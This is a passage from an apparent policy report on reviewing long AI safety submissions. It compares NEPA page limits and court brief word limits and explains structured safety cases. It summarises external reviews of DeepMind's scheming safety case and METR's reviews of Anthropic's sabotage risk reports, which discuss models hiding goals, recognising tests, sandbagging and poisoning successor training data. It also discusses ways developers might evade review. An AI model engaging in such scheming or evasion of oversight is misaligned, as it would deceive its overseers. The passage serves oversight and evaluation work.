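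Zapatka and Landau (2026), in *NEPA by the Numbers*, compared statements about energy projects from before and after the 2023 law, counting every 500 words of main text as one page. The median length fell from 260 pages to 212, and the average fell from 317 to 269. They call this reduction real but modest, and caution that it is only a correlation. More than a third of the later statements exceed 300 pages, the legal maximum for even the most complex projects.

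| Statements | What counts as a page | Up to 150 pages | Up to 300 pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| All subjects, 2013–2018 | Everything except appendices | 7% | 27% |
| All subjects, 2018 | Main text only | 19% | 51% |
| Energy projects, after June 2023 | 500 words of main text | 32% | 65% |

The table probably exaggerates the improvement, because each row uses a different way of counting and the last covers only energy. Agencies did much better with environmental assessments, a shorter type of review with a 75-page limit, and 83% of those on energy projects now comply. But their length hardly changed after 2023, probably because most were already short enough.

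Such a limit might not shorten the example submission at all. The 2,000 pages of appendices and 50,000 transcripts don't count toward it. The 100,000-word report counts as 200 pages at 500 words a page, which would be allowed if the reviewers accepted that the system was extraordinarily complex.

### Whether the material moved into appendices

Appendices were long even before Congress acted in 2023. In the 2013–2018 sample, they averaged 1,042 pages for final statements, partly because many agencies put public comments there. Mondaq's legal commentary *Recent Debt Ceiling Legislation Includes Several Significant Changes to NEPA* says that long analyses were already being moved into appendices to avoid the limits, and that the 2023 law was unlikely to stop this. The consultancy ICF's *New amendments to NEPA in the Fiscal Responsibility Act of 2023* predicts that the main document will become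 an extended executive summary and that the total length will not fall much.

These expectations come from experienced people and may well be right, but Zapatka and Landau did not measure appendices. The average fall of 48 pages is less than 5% of the average appendix in the earlier sample, so agencies could have moved all of those pages into the appendices without making the appendices noticeably longer.

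The government has since tried to close the gap. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Agency NEPA Procedures Template*, a model that agencies can adapt, reserves appendices for bulky supporting material such as data and statistical calculations. Agencies that follow it may not put further substantive analysis there or evade the limits by referring to other documents. According to the law firm Van Ness Feldman, many agencies are adopting restrictions on appendices. Enforcing such a restriction takes some of the time that the limit was supposed to save, because someone has to open the appendices and decide what counts as analysis.

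Agencies also count pages differently. The council's template sets the margins and font size, and pages with maps or tables count towards the limit. Under NASA's *Page limits*, maps, graphs and tables do not count. The legal scholar Dan Farber, in a post reproduced in The Smokey Wire's *Dan Farber Weighs in on NEPA Permitting Reform* (2023), asks why anyone still uses page limits instead of word counts. He worries that authors will leave out maps and graphics that would have helped the public. The same could happen to charts of test results in a safety case, so an AI reviewer who wants a limit should count words.

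### Whether reviews became faster or better

Reviews did become faster, but mostly before the 2023 law. According to the Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025), the median time to complete a statement fell from 3.6 years in 2019 to 2.5 years in 2021 and 2.2 years in 2024. Agencies had begun many of the recent statements before the law changed, and the council expects the law's full effects to take several more years to appear. Even then, it will be hard to separate the effect of the page limits from that of the deadline Congress set at the same time.

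Saving reading time is unlikely to shorten reviews much. At 240 words a minute, 48 pages of 500 words take an hour and 40 minutes to read, and the whole process lasts more than two years. Writing less could save more time. In June 2026, three years after Congress passed the limits, the EPA proposed adding them to its own procedures, arguing that shorter documents "could facilitate more timely reviews" (Guillén, 2026, *EPA floats changes to NEPA implementation rules*).

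Reusing earlier work may save more time than cutting pages. Zapatka and Landau found that energy statements building on an earlier, broader review took a median of 593 days, compared with 1,087 for standard ones. The samples are small, and the figures leave out the time spent on the earlier review. An AI developer could likewise refer to a section that reviewers have already checked, if the developer shows that the section still applies to the new model.

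Nobody has shown whether the statements improved. Zapatka and Landau did not assess quality, and the law may have increased the pressure to publish unfinished work. Under the council's template, an agency normally publishes its statement on the day of the deadline, as complete as the agency can make it.

The threat of lawsuits probably affects length more than any page limit does. Legal Planet's *Will the NEPA Amendments Speed Up Permitting* (2024) calls the limits symbolic, because no agency will leave out information if doing so might lose it a court case. In the dispute that led to the Supreme Court's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), a federal board had written a statement of more than 3,600 pages about an 88-mile railway line in Utah. An appeals court still rejected it, because the board had not fully analysed the oil drilling and refining that the line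 might encourage.

The Supreme Court reversed that decision in May 2025. It held that the board did not have to analyse those separate projects, and that judges should generally defer to an agency's choices about how long and detailed a statement should be. The majority wrote that strict courts had caused "litigation-averse agencies" to prepare "ever longer" statements, as quoted in Mondaq's *US Supreme Court Instructs Courts to Provide Substantial Deference to Agencies*.

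Agencies have since done well in court. Danko, Hernandez and Wagner count 12 appeals decided after the ruling that year in *Recent NEPA Case Law (2025)*, of which agencies won 11 outright and one in part. Their figures imply 11 outright wins in 19 cases earlier in the year. In one of the later cases, judges accepted an analysis that was admittedly brief. The numbers are small, and a win in court does not prove that a review was good. But an agency that no longer expects to lose over a missing detail has less reason to add pages, and any effect on the length of statements may take a few years to appear.

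Developers usually want the release to go ahead, so an AI review team that reassures them about omissions should be more careful than the Supreme Court about letting authors decide what matters.

### Why word limits work for court briefs

Word limits on appeal briefs are much more effective. In US federal appeals courts, a party's main brief can normally have up to 13,000 words, about an eighth the length of the report in the example submission. The lawyer certifies the word count, and anyone with the file can check it in a minute. Judges can strike an overlong brief and order a shorter one, and the Supreme Court's clerk sends back petitions that break the format rules. Judges also punish attempts to evade the limit. In *Pi-Net v. JPMorgan Chase* (2015), an appeals court dismissed the case after Pi-Net's lawyer ran words together to reduce the count.

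Enforcement is only part of the explanation. A lawyer can safely leave things out because the evidence is already in the trial record, which the judges can consult. The appendix to a brief consists mainly of extracts from that record, so it is a poor place to hide new arguments. Appeal judges have also refused to consider arguments that a lawyer merely adopts from another document. And if a brief omits a fact that hurts its author's case, the opponent has a strong incentive to point it out.

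An AI review team can copy the word limit and, if the developer has agreed, return submissions that exceed it. But the team usually has no opposing party to challenge the submission and no independent record to check it against. The developer runs most of the tests, chooses which results to report and writes the argument. If it leaves out a bad result to save space, probably nobody outside the company will know.

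A review body can supply part of what is missing by requiring developers to keep a complete record of their tests, and by giving an outside tester or the company's own internal critics 3,000 words to answer the safety case. Anthropic's pilot risk report came with two such reviews. But a paid critic is probably less motivated than a party that could lose a lawsuit.

### What AI laws require

The main AI rules specify what developers must report but not how long the report can be. Companies that sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) agree to send the EU's AI Office a Model Report on each of their most capable models. In it they justify releasing the model and state the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. They also supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and more if the AI Office asks. When they update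 the report, they add a list of changes. They publish a summary of the report if the public needs the information to assess or reduce serious risks.

Elsewhere in the code, a form for basic facts about a model recommends word counts for some answers, mostly up to a few hundred words, but the code sets no length for the safety report.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. The summaries must include the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Developers can put this information in a larger document, such as a system card, so a summary in the middle of a 300-page card would comply. The law does little to help readers find it.

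New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have required developers to keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat their tests. Later amendments brought the act close to California's law, and neither law limits the length of developers' documents.

None of these rules stops a review body from setting its own limit on a summary or a core document. A limit on the whole submission would be riskier, since the developer might have to leave out something the law requires.

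### The case against limits

Developers publish cards of hundreds of pages largely by choice, and they could easily stop. A developer that dislikes publishing bad news could cite a length limit to justify publishing less. xAI released no extensive card for any Grok model before Grok 4.6, so outsiders cannot assume that a developer will publish even basic details. If the most open companies shorten their reports to meet a limit, the others will have a lower standard to match.

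Authors are also poor judges of what readers will find important. An author who had to cut Anthropic's August risk report by half might in good faith have removed the passage about contractor chats, which The Next Web considered the most serious finding. Nobody outside Anthropic would then have known to ask for it.

Readers can find mistakes in a short document by checking it against a longer one. They could notice the conflicting ratings of alignment risk in Anthropic's June card only because Anthropic had published the full assessment as well as the summary.

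A public report also has many readers outside the review team. A biologist may read 20 pages of it, a security researcher another 30, and a rival developer the description of one test. Together they may check more than three reviewers could. A limit based on the reviewers' hours would take material away from these readers, even though the report's length is not a problem for them. Staff may also run a test more carefully if they know they must document it in full.

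Requiring the author to vouch for the omissions only partly answers this objection. Under the council's template, an official certifies that anything the agency left out or treated briefly was comparatively unimportant. This makes one person responsible, but readers cannot check the official's claim without seeing what is missing.

These are strong reasons not to limit what a developer publishes or gives reviewers access to, but much weaker reasons not to limit the part that every reviewer must read, provided the full record stays available. Some risk remains, because boards and journalists will often read only the short part, and the developer decides what goes into it. Reviewers can reduce that risk by choosing some of the contents.

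### Four limits applied to the example submission

A review body could cap the length of the whole submission, cap a core document but not the appendices, cap the number of claims the safety argument depends on, or give the developer a limit based on reviewer hours. The three reviewers in the example have 405 hours for reading and checking, after reserving a quarter of their time for writing and questions.

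| Design | Rule in this example | Hours reading | Hours checking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | Everyone reads all 2,300 pages | 167 | 400 | 567 |
| Hard cap | 300 pages for everything, including appendices | 21 | Up to 400 | Up to 421 |
| Capped core | A core of 25,000 words, with open appendices | 5 | 400 | 405 |
| Cap on claims | 20 load-bearing claims, with five pieces of evidence each | 21 | 100 | 121 |
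| Budget | Any mix of words and evidence that takes up to 405 hours | 21 | 384 | 405 |

The sizes of the limits are illustrative, and nobody has tested these designs on AI safety cases. The last two rows assume that everyone reads the 100,000-word report and opens the appendices only to check evidence.

A **hard cap** is the easiest limit to understand and enforce, and it treats every developer alike. But the example developer would have to remove 87% of its pages, including most of the evidence that reviewers need to check, so much of the time saved would come from checking less evidence. A developer could also get around the cap by linking to a website or by splitting the submission into several documents, as some already do for other reasons. A hard cap suits a board briefing, but not the safety case itself.

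With a **capped core**, the developer sets out its whole argument in 25,000 words and keeps the evidence in appendices. The cap itself saves only 16 hours, because the reviewers could have read the 100,000-word report in 21 hours and opened the appendices only when needed. The greater benefit is that all three reviewers, and probably the board, will read the whole core.

A developer could evade this limit by moving awkward results into the appendices, or by citing a whole appendix in support of a claim. The review body can require developers to cite the exact location of each piece of evidence, and can treat a serious contrary result as undisclosed if it appears only in an appendix. Reviewers still need to sample the appendices to find such results.

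**A cap on load-bearing claims** is the only cap that directly reduces checking, which takes far more time than reading in the example. With 20 claims and five pieces of evidence for each, the reviewers can check everything twice in 100 hours and have about 14 hours left for each claim. They could use that time to question an experiment's design or ask for a new test.

The easiest way around the cap is to combine claims. The claim "Our safeguards prevent serious misuse" could cover how often a filter works, how quickly staff respond and whether users can bypass both. Reviewers should be able to split such a claim and count the parts separately. Splitting claims won't help if the system itself becomes more complicated, which is why Persson doubts that format rules are enough. An honest developer may also need more than 20 claims for a complicated system, so it should be able to ask for a higher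 limit and publish the reasons.

Under a budget based on reviewer hours, the developer chooses how to use the available time. With a 100,000-word report, it can cite evidence in 384 places, or in only 238 if it wants all three reviewers to read the appendices too.

The main weakness is that an unsupported claim takes almost no time to review, so a developer could save hours by leaving out evidence. The review body should therefore treat claims without evidence as unproven. A developer could also cite experiments that are harder to check. If each check took 45 minutes instead of half an hour, checking the 384 pieces of evidence twice would take 576 hours. Finally, an understaffed review team would have a small budget and might accept a thin submission. To prevent this, the team should decide what evidence it needs before it sets the budget. If that evidence doesn't fit, it should add people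 or move the deadline.

Combining these limits would probably work better than using any one alone. Suppose the example developer writes a core of 25,000 words with up to 20 load-bearing claims, plus appendices of any length. The reviewers check the 100 most important pieces of evidence twice and the other 300 once. Reading the core and checking the evidence takes 255 of their 405 hours. In the remaining 150 hours, they can read 500 transcripts and 1,000 appendix pages chosen at random, spending six minutes on each. They would then have a 50% chance of reading a decisive page that the developer had left in the appendices.

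## Requiring explicit claims linked to evidence

A cap on load-bearing claims works only if reviewers can tell what the claims are and which evidence supports each one. This can be hard in an ordinary report, which may spread a claim over several paragraphs, qualify it in an appendix and leave readers to guess which results it depends on. A structured safety case states each claim in a single sentence with its evidence attached, so a reviewer can test one claim at a time.

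### The parts of a structured argument

Claims Argument Evidence (CAE), a widely used framework, builds a safety case from a few kinds of parts. A claim is a statement that can be true or false. Evidence supports claims, and the argument is the reasoning that connects evidence to claims and smaller claims to larger ones. A side-warrant explains why one of those steps is valid, for example why three smaller claims together establish a larger one. A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim or the step from evidence to claim.

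Suppose the developer in the example wants to show that the public cannot use its model to make a biological weapon. Its claims might form this tree:

- Main claim: for the next six months, no member of the public will get serious help with a biological weapon from the model.
  - Claim 1: the filter blocks at least 99% of requests for such help. Evidence: it blocked 1,986 of 2,000 test requests.
  - Claim 2: staff quickly stop anyone who keeps trying. Evidence: in a drill, they closed 19 of 20 test accounts within an hour.
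  - Claim 3: every public request passes through the filter. Evidence: an engineer's map of all connections to the model.
  - Side-warrant: serious help takes many answers, and staff will close an account before its owner has collected enough of them.

A reviewer who looks up only the first citation will find that 1,986 out of 2,000 is 99.3% and accept claim 1. But if each attempt has a 0.7% chance of getting past the filter, a person who makes 200 attempts has a 75% chance of succeeding at least once. The main claim therefore depends mostly on claim 2 and the side-warrant. The reviewer should ask how many requests a person can send in an hour, and whether they can open a new account after staff close the old one.

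Some defeaters contradict a claim. For example, a single customer with an unfiltered connection would make claim 3 false. Others weaken the inference from the evidence to the claim, even when the evidence is accurate. If the people who built the filter also wrote the 2,000 test requests, the 99.3% figure may be accurate but still be weak evidence of how the filter handles requests written by strangers.

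### Goal Structuring Notation and Assurance 2.0

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s, is a standard way of drawing such a tree. Rectangles contain the claims, or "goals". Parallelograms contain the strategy for breaking a goal into smaller ones, and circles contain the evidence. Other shapes record context and assumptions. A small diamond under a goal means the goal is still undeveloped, so a reviewer can quickly find the unfinished parts of a safety case, of which the Nimrod case had many.

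Safety researchers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby set out a stricter method, Assurance 2.0, in a 2021 manifesto. Authors who follow it justify each step with a side-warrant and record the defeaters they looked for and how they answered them. They aim for "indefeasible confidence", meaning that no remaining credible doubt could change the conclusion. They can also use "theories", reusable explanations of why a type of test or safeguard works. A reviewer who has already checked a theory only has to decide whether it fits the new case.

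Bloomfield and Rushby use confirmation theory to weigh evidence. The reviewer asks how much more likely a result would be if the claim were true than if it were false. If the filter's builders wrote the 2,000 test requests, a good filter would block nearly all of them, but so would a poor one that recognises only the builders' phrasing. The result therefore hardly helps the reviewer tell whether the filter is good.

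A safety case can lay out claims and evidence in a tree and still lack an argument connecting them. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, give an example from a published AI safety case template. The template places evidence directly under the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, with no argument linking the two, so readers have to guess why the evidence is enough.

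### Checking claims in the example submission

Suppose the conclusion of the 300-page report depends on 40 claims, each supported by three pieces of evidence. For each claim, a reviewer needs about half an hour per piece of evidence and another hour and a half to test the side-warrant and look for defeaters, which adds up to about three hours. If a second reviewer repeats the work, checking all the claims takes about 240 hours (40 × 3 × 2).

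The team has 405 hours for reading and checking. After all three members read the report, which takes 21 hours, and check the claims, they have 144 hours left. They can use 140 of those hours to check each of the other 280 of the report's 400 citations once.

The figure of three hours per claim is an assumption. At 4.8 hours per claim, the 40 claims would take all the time left after reading, and nobody would look at the other citations.

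If the developer has not listed its claims, the reviewers have to extract them, and they may test a claim the developer never meant to make. They can avoid this by sending the developer their list and asking it to correct the wording before they start testing.

### The review of Google DeepMind's safety case

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro that addressed scheming, in which an AI covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. DeepMind first argued that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it had both situational awareness (an understanding of what it is and where it is running) and stealth as good as that of the most skilled humans. It then used test results to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of the two.

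*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes how six outsiders checked this argument using Assurance 2.0. Between them they knew safety engineering, AI governance, machine learning and AI testing, though some had never worked on a safety case. Bloomfield helped design and write up the review, so it is not an independent test of his method.

The reviewers took these steps:

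1. They studied safety cases and the review method.
2. Each member read DeepMind's paper alone and wrote down any doubts.
3. They examined the purpose, scope and logic of the case.
4. They drew a model of the system, including the tools and people around it.
5. They listed ways in which the system could cause severe harm and worked out four of them in detail.
6. They weighed the evidence and searched for counterexamples.
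7. They wrote three "counter-cases", which are structured arguments that a safety case is inadequate.

They praised DeepMind for setting out its argument, and some of its own possible defeaters, more explicitly than most developers do. But they found that the paper lacked basic information:

| What reviewers need | What they found in DeepMind's paper |
|---|---|
| The decision that the case supports | Unclear: DeepMind may have used the case to decide on deployment or published it only as research |
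| A definition of severe harm | None |
| A description of the system | Little about the tools, memory and monitoring around the model |
| The place of use | "Internal deployment", which could mean DeepMind or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees |
| The period of validity | Immediate successors within four months, with no measurable limit |
| The remaining risk | No estimate, and no explanation of why it is acceptable |

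To continue, the reviewers supplied their own definition of severe harm: losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties.

They then tested the first part of the argument. DeepMind had reasoned that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, so a model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. The reviewers offered two counterexamples in which people caused severe harm without any stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012, faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million.

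Both counterexamples were accidents, so they show that oversight can miss a mistake, but not that it would miss sabotage. Knight's loss was also less than half the reviewers' threshold for severe harm. Still, CrowdStrike alone refutes the unqualified claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. DeepMind had labelled its support for that claim "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found little more than a short paragraph of analogy.

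On the second part, the reviewers found moderate support for the narrow claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro does not reliably show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacks such stealth in real use. They reached the same verdict on situational awareness. DeepMind had tested only the language model, one of eleven components in the reviewers' model of the system. Memory, tools and instructions could give the complete system knowledge that the language model lacked in the tests. DeepMind had also not ruled out sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test.

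The three counter-cases are objections to the reliance on such tests, the reliance on human oversight, and the lack of any evidence about DeepMind's own processes and organisation. The third follows the practice of industries such as aviation, where a manufacturer cannot justify a product by testing alone.

The reviewers advise a review team to decide for itself how the system could cause harm, how serious that harm would be and which parts of the case are weakest before it reads the developer's answers. Each member should do this alone before the group discusses it. Otherwise the team tends to adopt the developer's list of risks, or that of its most confident member. The two reviewers who weighed the evidence formally found that doing so helped their own thinking, but they could not use the results directly, so a team short of time can probably skip this step.

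The reviewers also recommend sometimes rejecting a case early. They could see on first reading that this case was incomplete, before they began six weeks of structured work. With closer contact, they could have rejected it then and asked DeepMind for the missing risk analysis and system model. A review body can build this into its acceptance check by requiring a definition of the harm, a description of the system and an expiry date.

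The reviewers judged the paper by the standard for justifying a release, though DeepMind may never have meant it for that purpose. Their findings are therefore more useful for learning what a real submission needs than for judging whether DeepMind made a bad decision.

### How METR grades each claim

A developer can reach the right conclusion with a poor argument, so METR grades the two separately. In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which concerns the model Claude Opus 4.6, the evaluators asked three questions about each major claim:

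- Adequacy of information: does the developer explain the evidence clearly, or could it easily clear up ambiguities by sharing more?
- Analytical rigour: does the reasoning support the claim, and is the developer as confident as it should be?
- Agreement: does METR believe the claim, given the evidence in the report and from elsewhere?

For the first two questions, METR uses three grades. "Sufficient" means that it found at most minor issues. "Significant issues" create real uncertainty about a claim but do not overturn the report's main conclusion. "Critical issues" are serious enough that METR would disagree with that conclusion. METR gave no critical grades in this review. These are some of the grades it did give:

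| Anthropic's claim | Analytical rigour | Adequacy of information | METR's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| The risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions is very low but not negligible. | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |
| The alignment assessment found no evidence of dangerous, coherent misaligned goals. | Sufficient | Sufficient | Agree |
| The model is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment. | Significant issues | Sufficient | Uncertain |
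| The model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by poisoning the training data of later models. | Significant issues | Sufficient | Mostly agree |

The second and third rows show why reviewers should keep claims separate. METR accepted that the assessment had found nothing, but doubted that it would have found hidden goals if they existed, partly because the model may recognise tests. Anthropic relied on the same assessment in its arguments about three of eight routes to harm. METR marked down those three arguments and accepted the other five. Without separate claims, reviewers would have to search a report for every passage the weakness affects.

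METR also noticed that the 2026 report's list of load-bearing claims left out one that Anthropic had included in its 2025 pilot report, which METR assessed in *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). The omitted claim was that no other major AI developer used a Claude model at scale. If that were untrue, the 2026 report's argument about sabotage at other developers would be much weaker. A reviewer can spot such an omission in minutes by comparing the two numbered lists.

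Anthropic revised its report after METR's first version of the review, and METR withdrew two significant issues and six minor ones. Anthropic settled some other points in private messages, which outside readers cannot check. METR said it would have been less confident in its overall conclusion if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

### The staff survey

By early 2026, Anthropic's models scored so well on most of its tests of independent research that those tests could no longer rule out danger. The company therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to judge whether Opus 4.6 could automate research. It asked them whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic wrote in its February risk report: "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets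 the threshold as defined."

This sentence carried much of the argument, so METR looked closely at what stood behind it.

| Where the information was | What METR found there |
|---|---|
| Risk report | None of the 16 thought the model met the threshold. |
| System card | Five had first answered otherwise: three said it was likely, and two said it was already possible. |
| Summaries of the follow-up | Anthropic had contacted those five and said they had misunderstood the threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. |
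| Private correspondence | One of the five never directly answered the question. |
| List of survey questions | The lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. |

Anthropic explained that the fifth person "was clearly answering something different". In its original review, METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one, and graded this a significant issue. METR proposed that it would be more accurate to say that one participant did not directly answer and that, after the follow-up, the other fifteen put the chance below 50%. METR dropped the issue from its updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

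METR missed this detail the first time. In its March review, it criticised the phrase "0 of 16" but wrote that all five people had changed their answers to negative ones. A few weeks later, it examined the survey again as the main support for a different claim and learned that one of them had not. Even skilled reviewers can miss something in a single check, so the claims a conclusion depends on are worth checking twice.

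The missing answer only changes the count from 16 to 15, so it matters less than the lowest option, "Unlikely". An employee who saw a 40% chance that the model could replace a researcher would have had to choose that option. If all 16 had thought so, Anthropic could have reported the same result, even though a 40% chance is not very low. A reviewer who only checked that the number in the report matched the survey would not have noticed this.

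The design of the survey may also have influenced the answers. Employees could see from its title and opening line that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had reached a higher risk level, and one table had questions about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Anthropic followed up only with the people whose answers implied more risk, which could lower the number of worrying answers but not raise it. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, though it received only summaries of those conversations. For future surveys, METR recommended more participants, neutral wording and an answer option for probabilities below 1%.

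Even a perfect survey would have left a gap in the argument. METR agreed that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research, but was uncertain whether this limitation was enough to make the risk low. If AI did all the experiments while people chose the direction, progress could still become dangerously fast. METR accepted Anthropic's overall conclusion that the risk was very low, but only because of its own tests and the model's record in months of public use.

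### The reviews of October and November 2026

Anthropic organized the misalignment section of its August risk report as eight numbered claims, several with subclaims. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that section for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They call their review "relatively lightweight" and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but removed nothing, and the reviewers changed no conclusions during the publication process.

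Numbered claims make this kind of quick review easier, but reviewers who see only the developer's document can check its reasoning, not the underlying records. METR had far more access for its November review of the section on automated research. The public version of the August report stated that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the company might plausibly exceed two overall. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

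Anthropic's public statement was consistent with its central estimate, but readers could not see how close that estimate was to the threshold. Reviewers can prevent this by asking for a number and a range whenever a developer says something is below a threshold.

The public often cannot trace a claim to its evidence because the developer has removed that evidence. Under its November agreement, METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material. In its wider assessment of Anthropic's research, METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers cannot check the withheld evidence, but they know which conclusions they are taking on trust. The DeepMind reviewers similarly suggest that developers state that confidential evidence exists, explain its role in the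 argument and show it to trusted reviewers.

### Does the structure improve reviews?

There is little evidence that writing out claims and drawing diagrams leads to better reviews. Feakins and colleagues note that the UK nuclear industry has used safety cases since 1965, and that carmakers, hospitals and the managers of high-rise buildings have since adopted them. This shows that the method is workable, but not that reviewers who use it find more faults than equally skilled people who just read the report carefully.

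The DeepMind review is the closest thing to a test, and its results are mixed. The lists members made on first reading already included many of the problems the team later described in detail, and the members with the most experience of AI and safety assurance spotted the most. They had studied the method the week before, which may have helped. But at the end of the project, the team found several important early doubts that the structured work had never followed up. One was that DeepMind had treated the ability to scheme as all or nothing, when a model might have it in part. A team should therefore keep its first list of doubts and return to it before finishing the review.

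A fair test would give two groups of reviewers the same report, with known faults planted in it, and ask only one group to use a claims tree. Until someone runs such a test, the best reason to require explicit claims is practical. Reviewers can use them to decide where to spend their limited hours, and readers can see which claims nobody checked.

Feakins and colleagues also warn of "paper safety", where a safety case only confirms a decision the company has already made. They think AI safety cases are especially prone to this because such cases focus on the moment of release. An aircraft engine is safe because of choices engineers made throughout its design, not just because test flights did not crash. A review team can ask which design or training decisions the developer changed because of the safety analysis. If it changed none, the analysis may have come too late to matter.

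### Should developers argue that their systems are safe?

The engineer Nancy Leveson has long warned that people who set out to show that a system is safe will notice the evidence that supports that conclusion. She advises reviewers to try to show that the system is unsafe, and the DeepMind reviewers took this approach. The opposite risk is that people who look only for faults will find some in any document. METR's separate grades are a sensible safeguard because a reviewer can record ten faults in an argument and still agree with its conclusion.

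Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has proposed a bigger change, in which companies would publish risk reports instead of safety cases. These reports would collect the evidence about risk and describe the biggest problems. The concern is that having to argue for safety will make a company reason badly, which Feakins and colleagues quote as the bad "epistemic effects" of safety cases. They reply that a proper safety case should grow out of evidence about risk gathered throughout development. They also note that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected "risk cases", which Haddon-Cave had recommended as a replacement for safety cases after the Nimrod accident.

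Cotra (2026), who works with METR but wrote *Evidence about risk should be transparent* in a personal capacity, thinks AI companies' claims about losing control of their systems are still too imprecise for anyone to confirm or disprove. No company's public claims cover all the important questions either. Cotra would rather have outside investigators form their own hypotheses, produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that other scientists can judge it.

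This is a real weakness of claim-by-claim review, since reviewers who follow the developer's list will not examine a danger the developer left out. The example team could avoid this by following the DeepMind reviewers' advice and spending its first day writing its own list of possible harms. But investigators cannot produce new evidence about everything in 30 working days, and someone still has to decide whether the release can go ahead.

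Developers can use both formats, as Anthropic's August risk report does with its numbered claims and list of limitations. Reviewers can ask for both, along with any important evidence that does not support one of the claims.

### How small doubts add up

An argument can be more likely wrong than right even when every step looks sound, and a reviewer who approves each step separately would miss this. If a conclusion depends on 100 independent steps, each with a 99% chance of being correct, the chance that all of them are correct is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

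For the 40 load-bearing claims in the example, the chance is 67%. To be 95% sure of all 40, the reviewers would need to be about 99.87% sure of each, and few tests of AI systems can justify that much confidence.

The multiplication assumes that the claims are independent and that the conclusion fails if any one of them does. Claims that depend on the same test will tend to be right or wrong together, so the true figure may be higher. A developer can also give several arguments, any one of which would be enough to support the conclusion. If either of two safeguards would prevent the harm, and each has an independent 90% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 99%.

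Anthropic's August report uses parallel reasons of this kind to support its third claim, that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is very unlikely. The four subclaims draw on earlier models, deliberately adversarial training, the specific training of the new models and the alignment assessment. The wording of the subclaims ranges from "somewhat unlikely" to "unlikely", so the stronger main claim depends on combining them. This is reasonable if the four have different weaknesses, but if models can recognise tests and hide their goals, the record of earlier models and the new assessment could both mislead in the same way.

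Reviewers should therefore ask the developer which claims must all be true, which ones back each other up and what they have in common. Multiplying the claims' probabilities is mainly useful for showing when a developer's overall confidence is higher than its separate claims can support. Reviewers should not treat the result as a measurement, because the probabilities are mostly judgments.

### When nobody can find the faulty step

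Some arguments are wrong even though no reviewer can locate the error. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, in research on AI debate. In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a human judges. One system breaks its case into smaller claims and the other challenges one of them, and this repeats until the dispute is small enough for the judge to settle.

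A dishonest debater can build an argument with so many steps that even the debater cannot tell which one is false. The opponent may be sure there is an error but has to guess where. If one step in 100 is wrong, a random challenge finds it 1% of the time. The judge cannot reject every argument that an opponent says contains a mistake, because a dishonest opponent could say that about a sound argument too.

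A safety submission can have the same problem without any dishonesty. Reviewers might check 40 claims, find nothing wrong with any of them and still think the conclusion is implausible.

In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a solution for AI debate called prover-estimator debate. One AI, the prover, breaks a claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability of being true. The prover then picks one of these estimates and argues that it is too high or too low, and the two repeat the process on that subclaim. The estimator only has to give probabilities that the prover cannot reliably show to be wrong, so it doesn't need to find any hidden error.

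They proved that, under certain assumptions, an honest debater can win this game with about as much computing power as its opponent. In earlier forms of debate, the honest debater might have needed vastly more. One assumption is that the argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the probabilities of the subclaims do not change the conclusion. The proof applies to idealised AI debaters, and nobody has shown that it holds for human reviewers reading a company's report.

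Reviewers can still borrow the procedure. Each member of the example team privately assigns a probability to every claim that the conclusion depends on, and the team sends the developer the average for each claim. The developer then supplies better evidence for any claim whose average it thinks is too low. This lets a reviewer record a doubt without having to prove exactly what is wrong, and leaves the developer to answer it.

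The stability assumption is also a reason to be wary of long arguments. If all 40 claims have to be true, lowering each estimate from 99% to 98% reduces the chance that the whole argument is correct from 67% to 45%, and no reviewer can reliably tell 98% from 99%. When such small differences change the conclusion that much, the team should ask the developer for a shorter argument, or for a safeguard that would still prevent the harm if one of the claims were false.

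## Using AI to read a large submission

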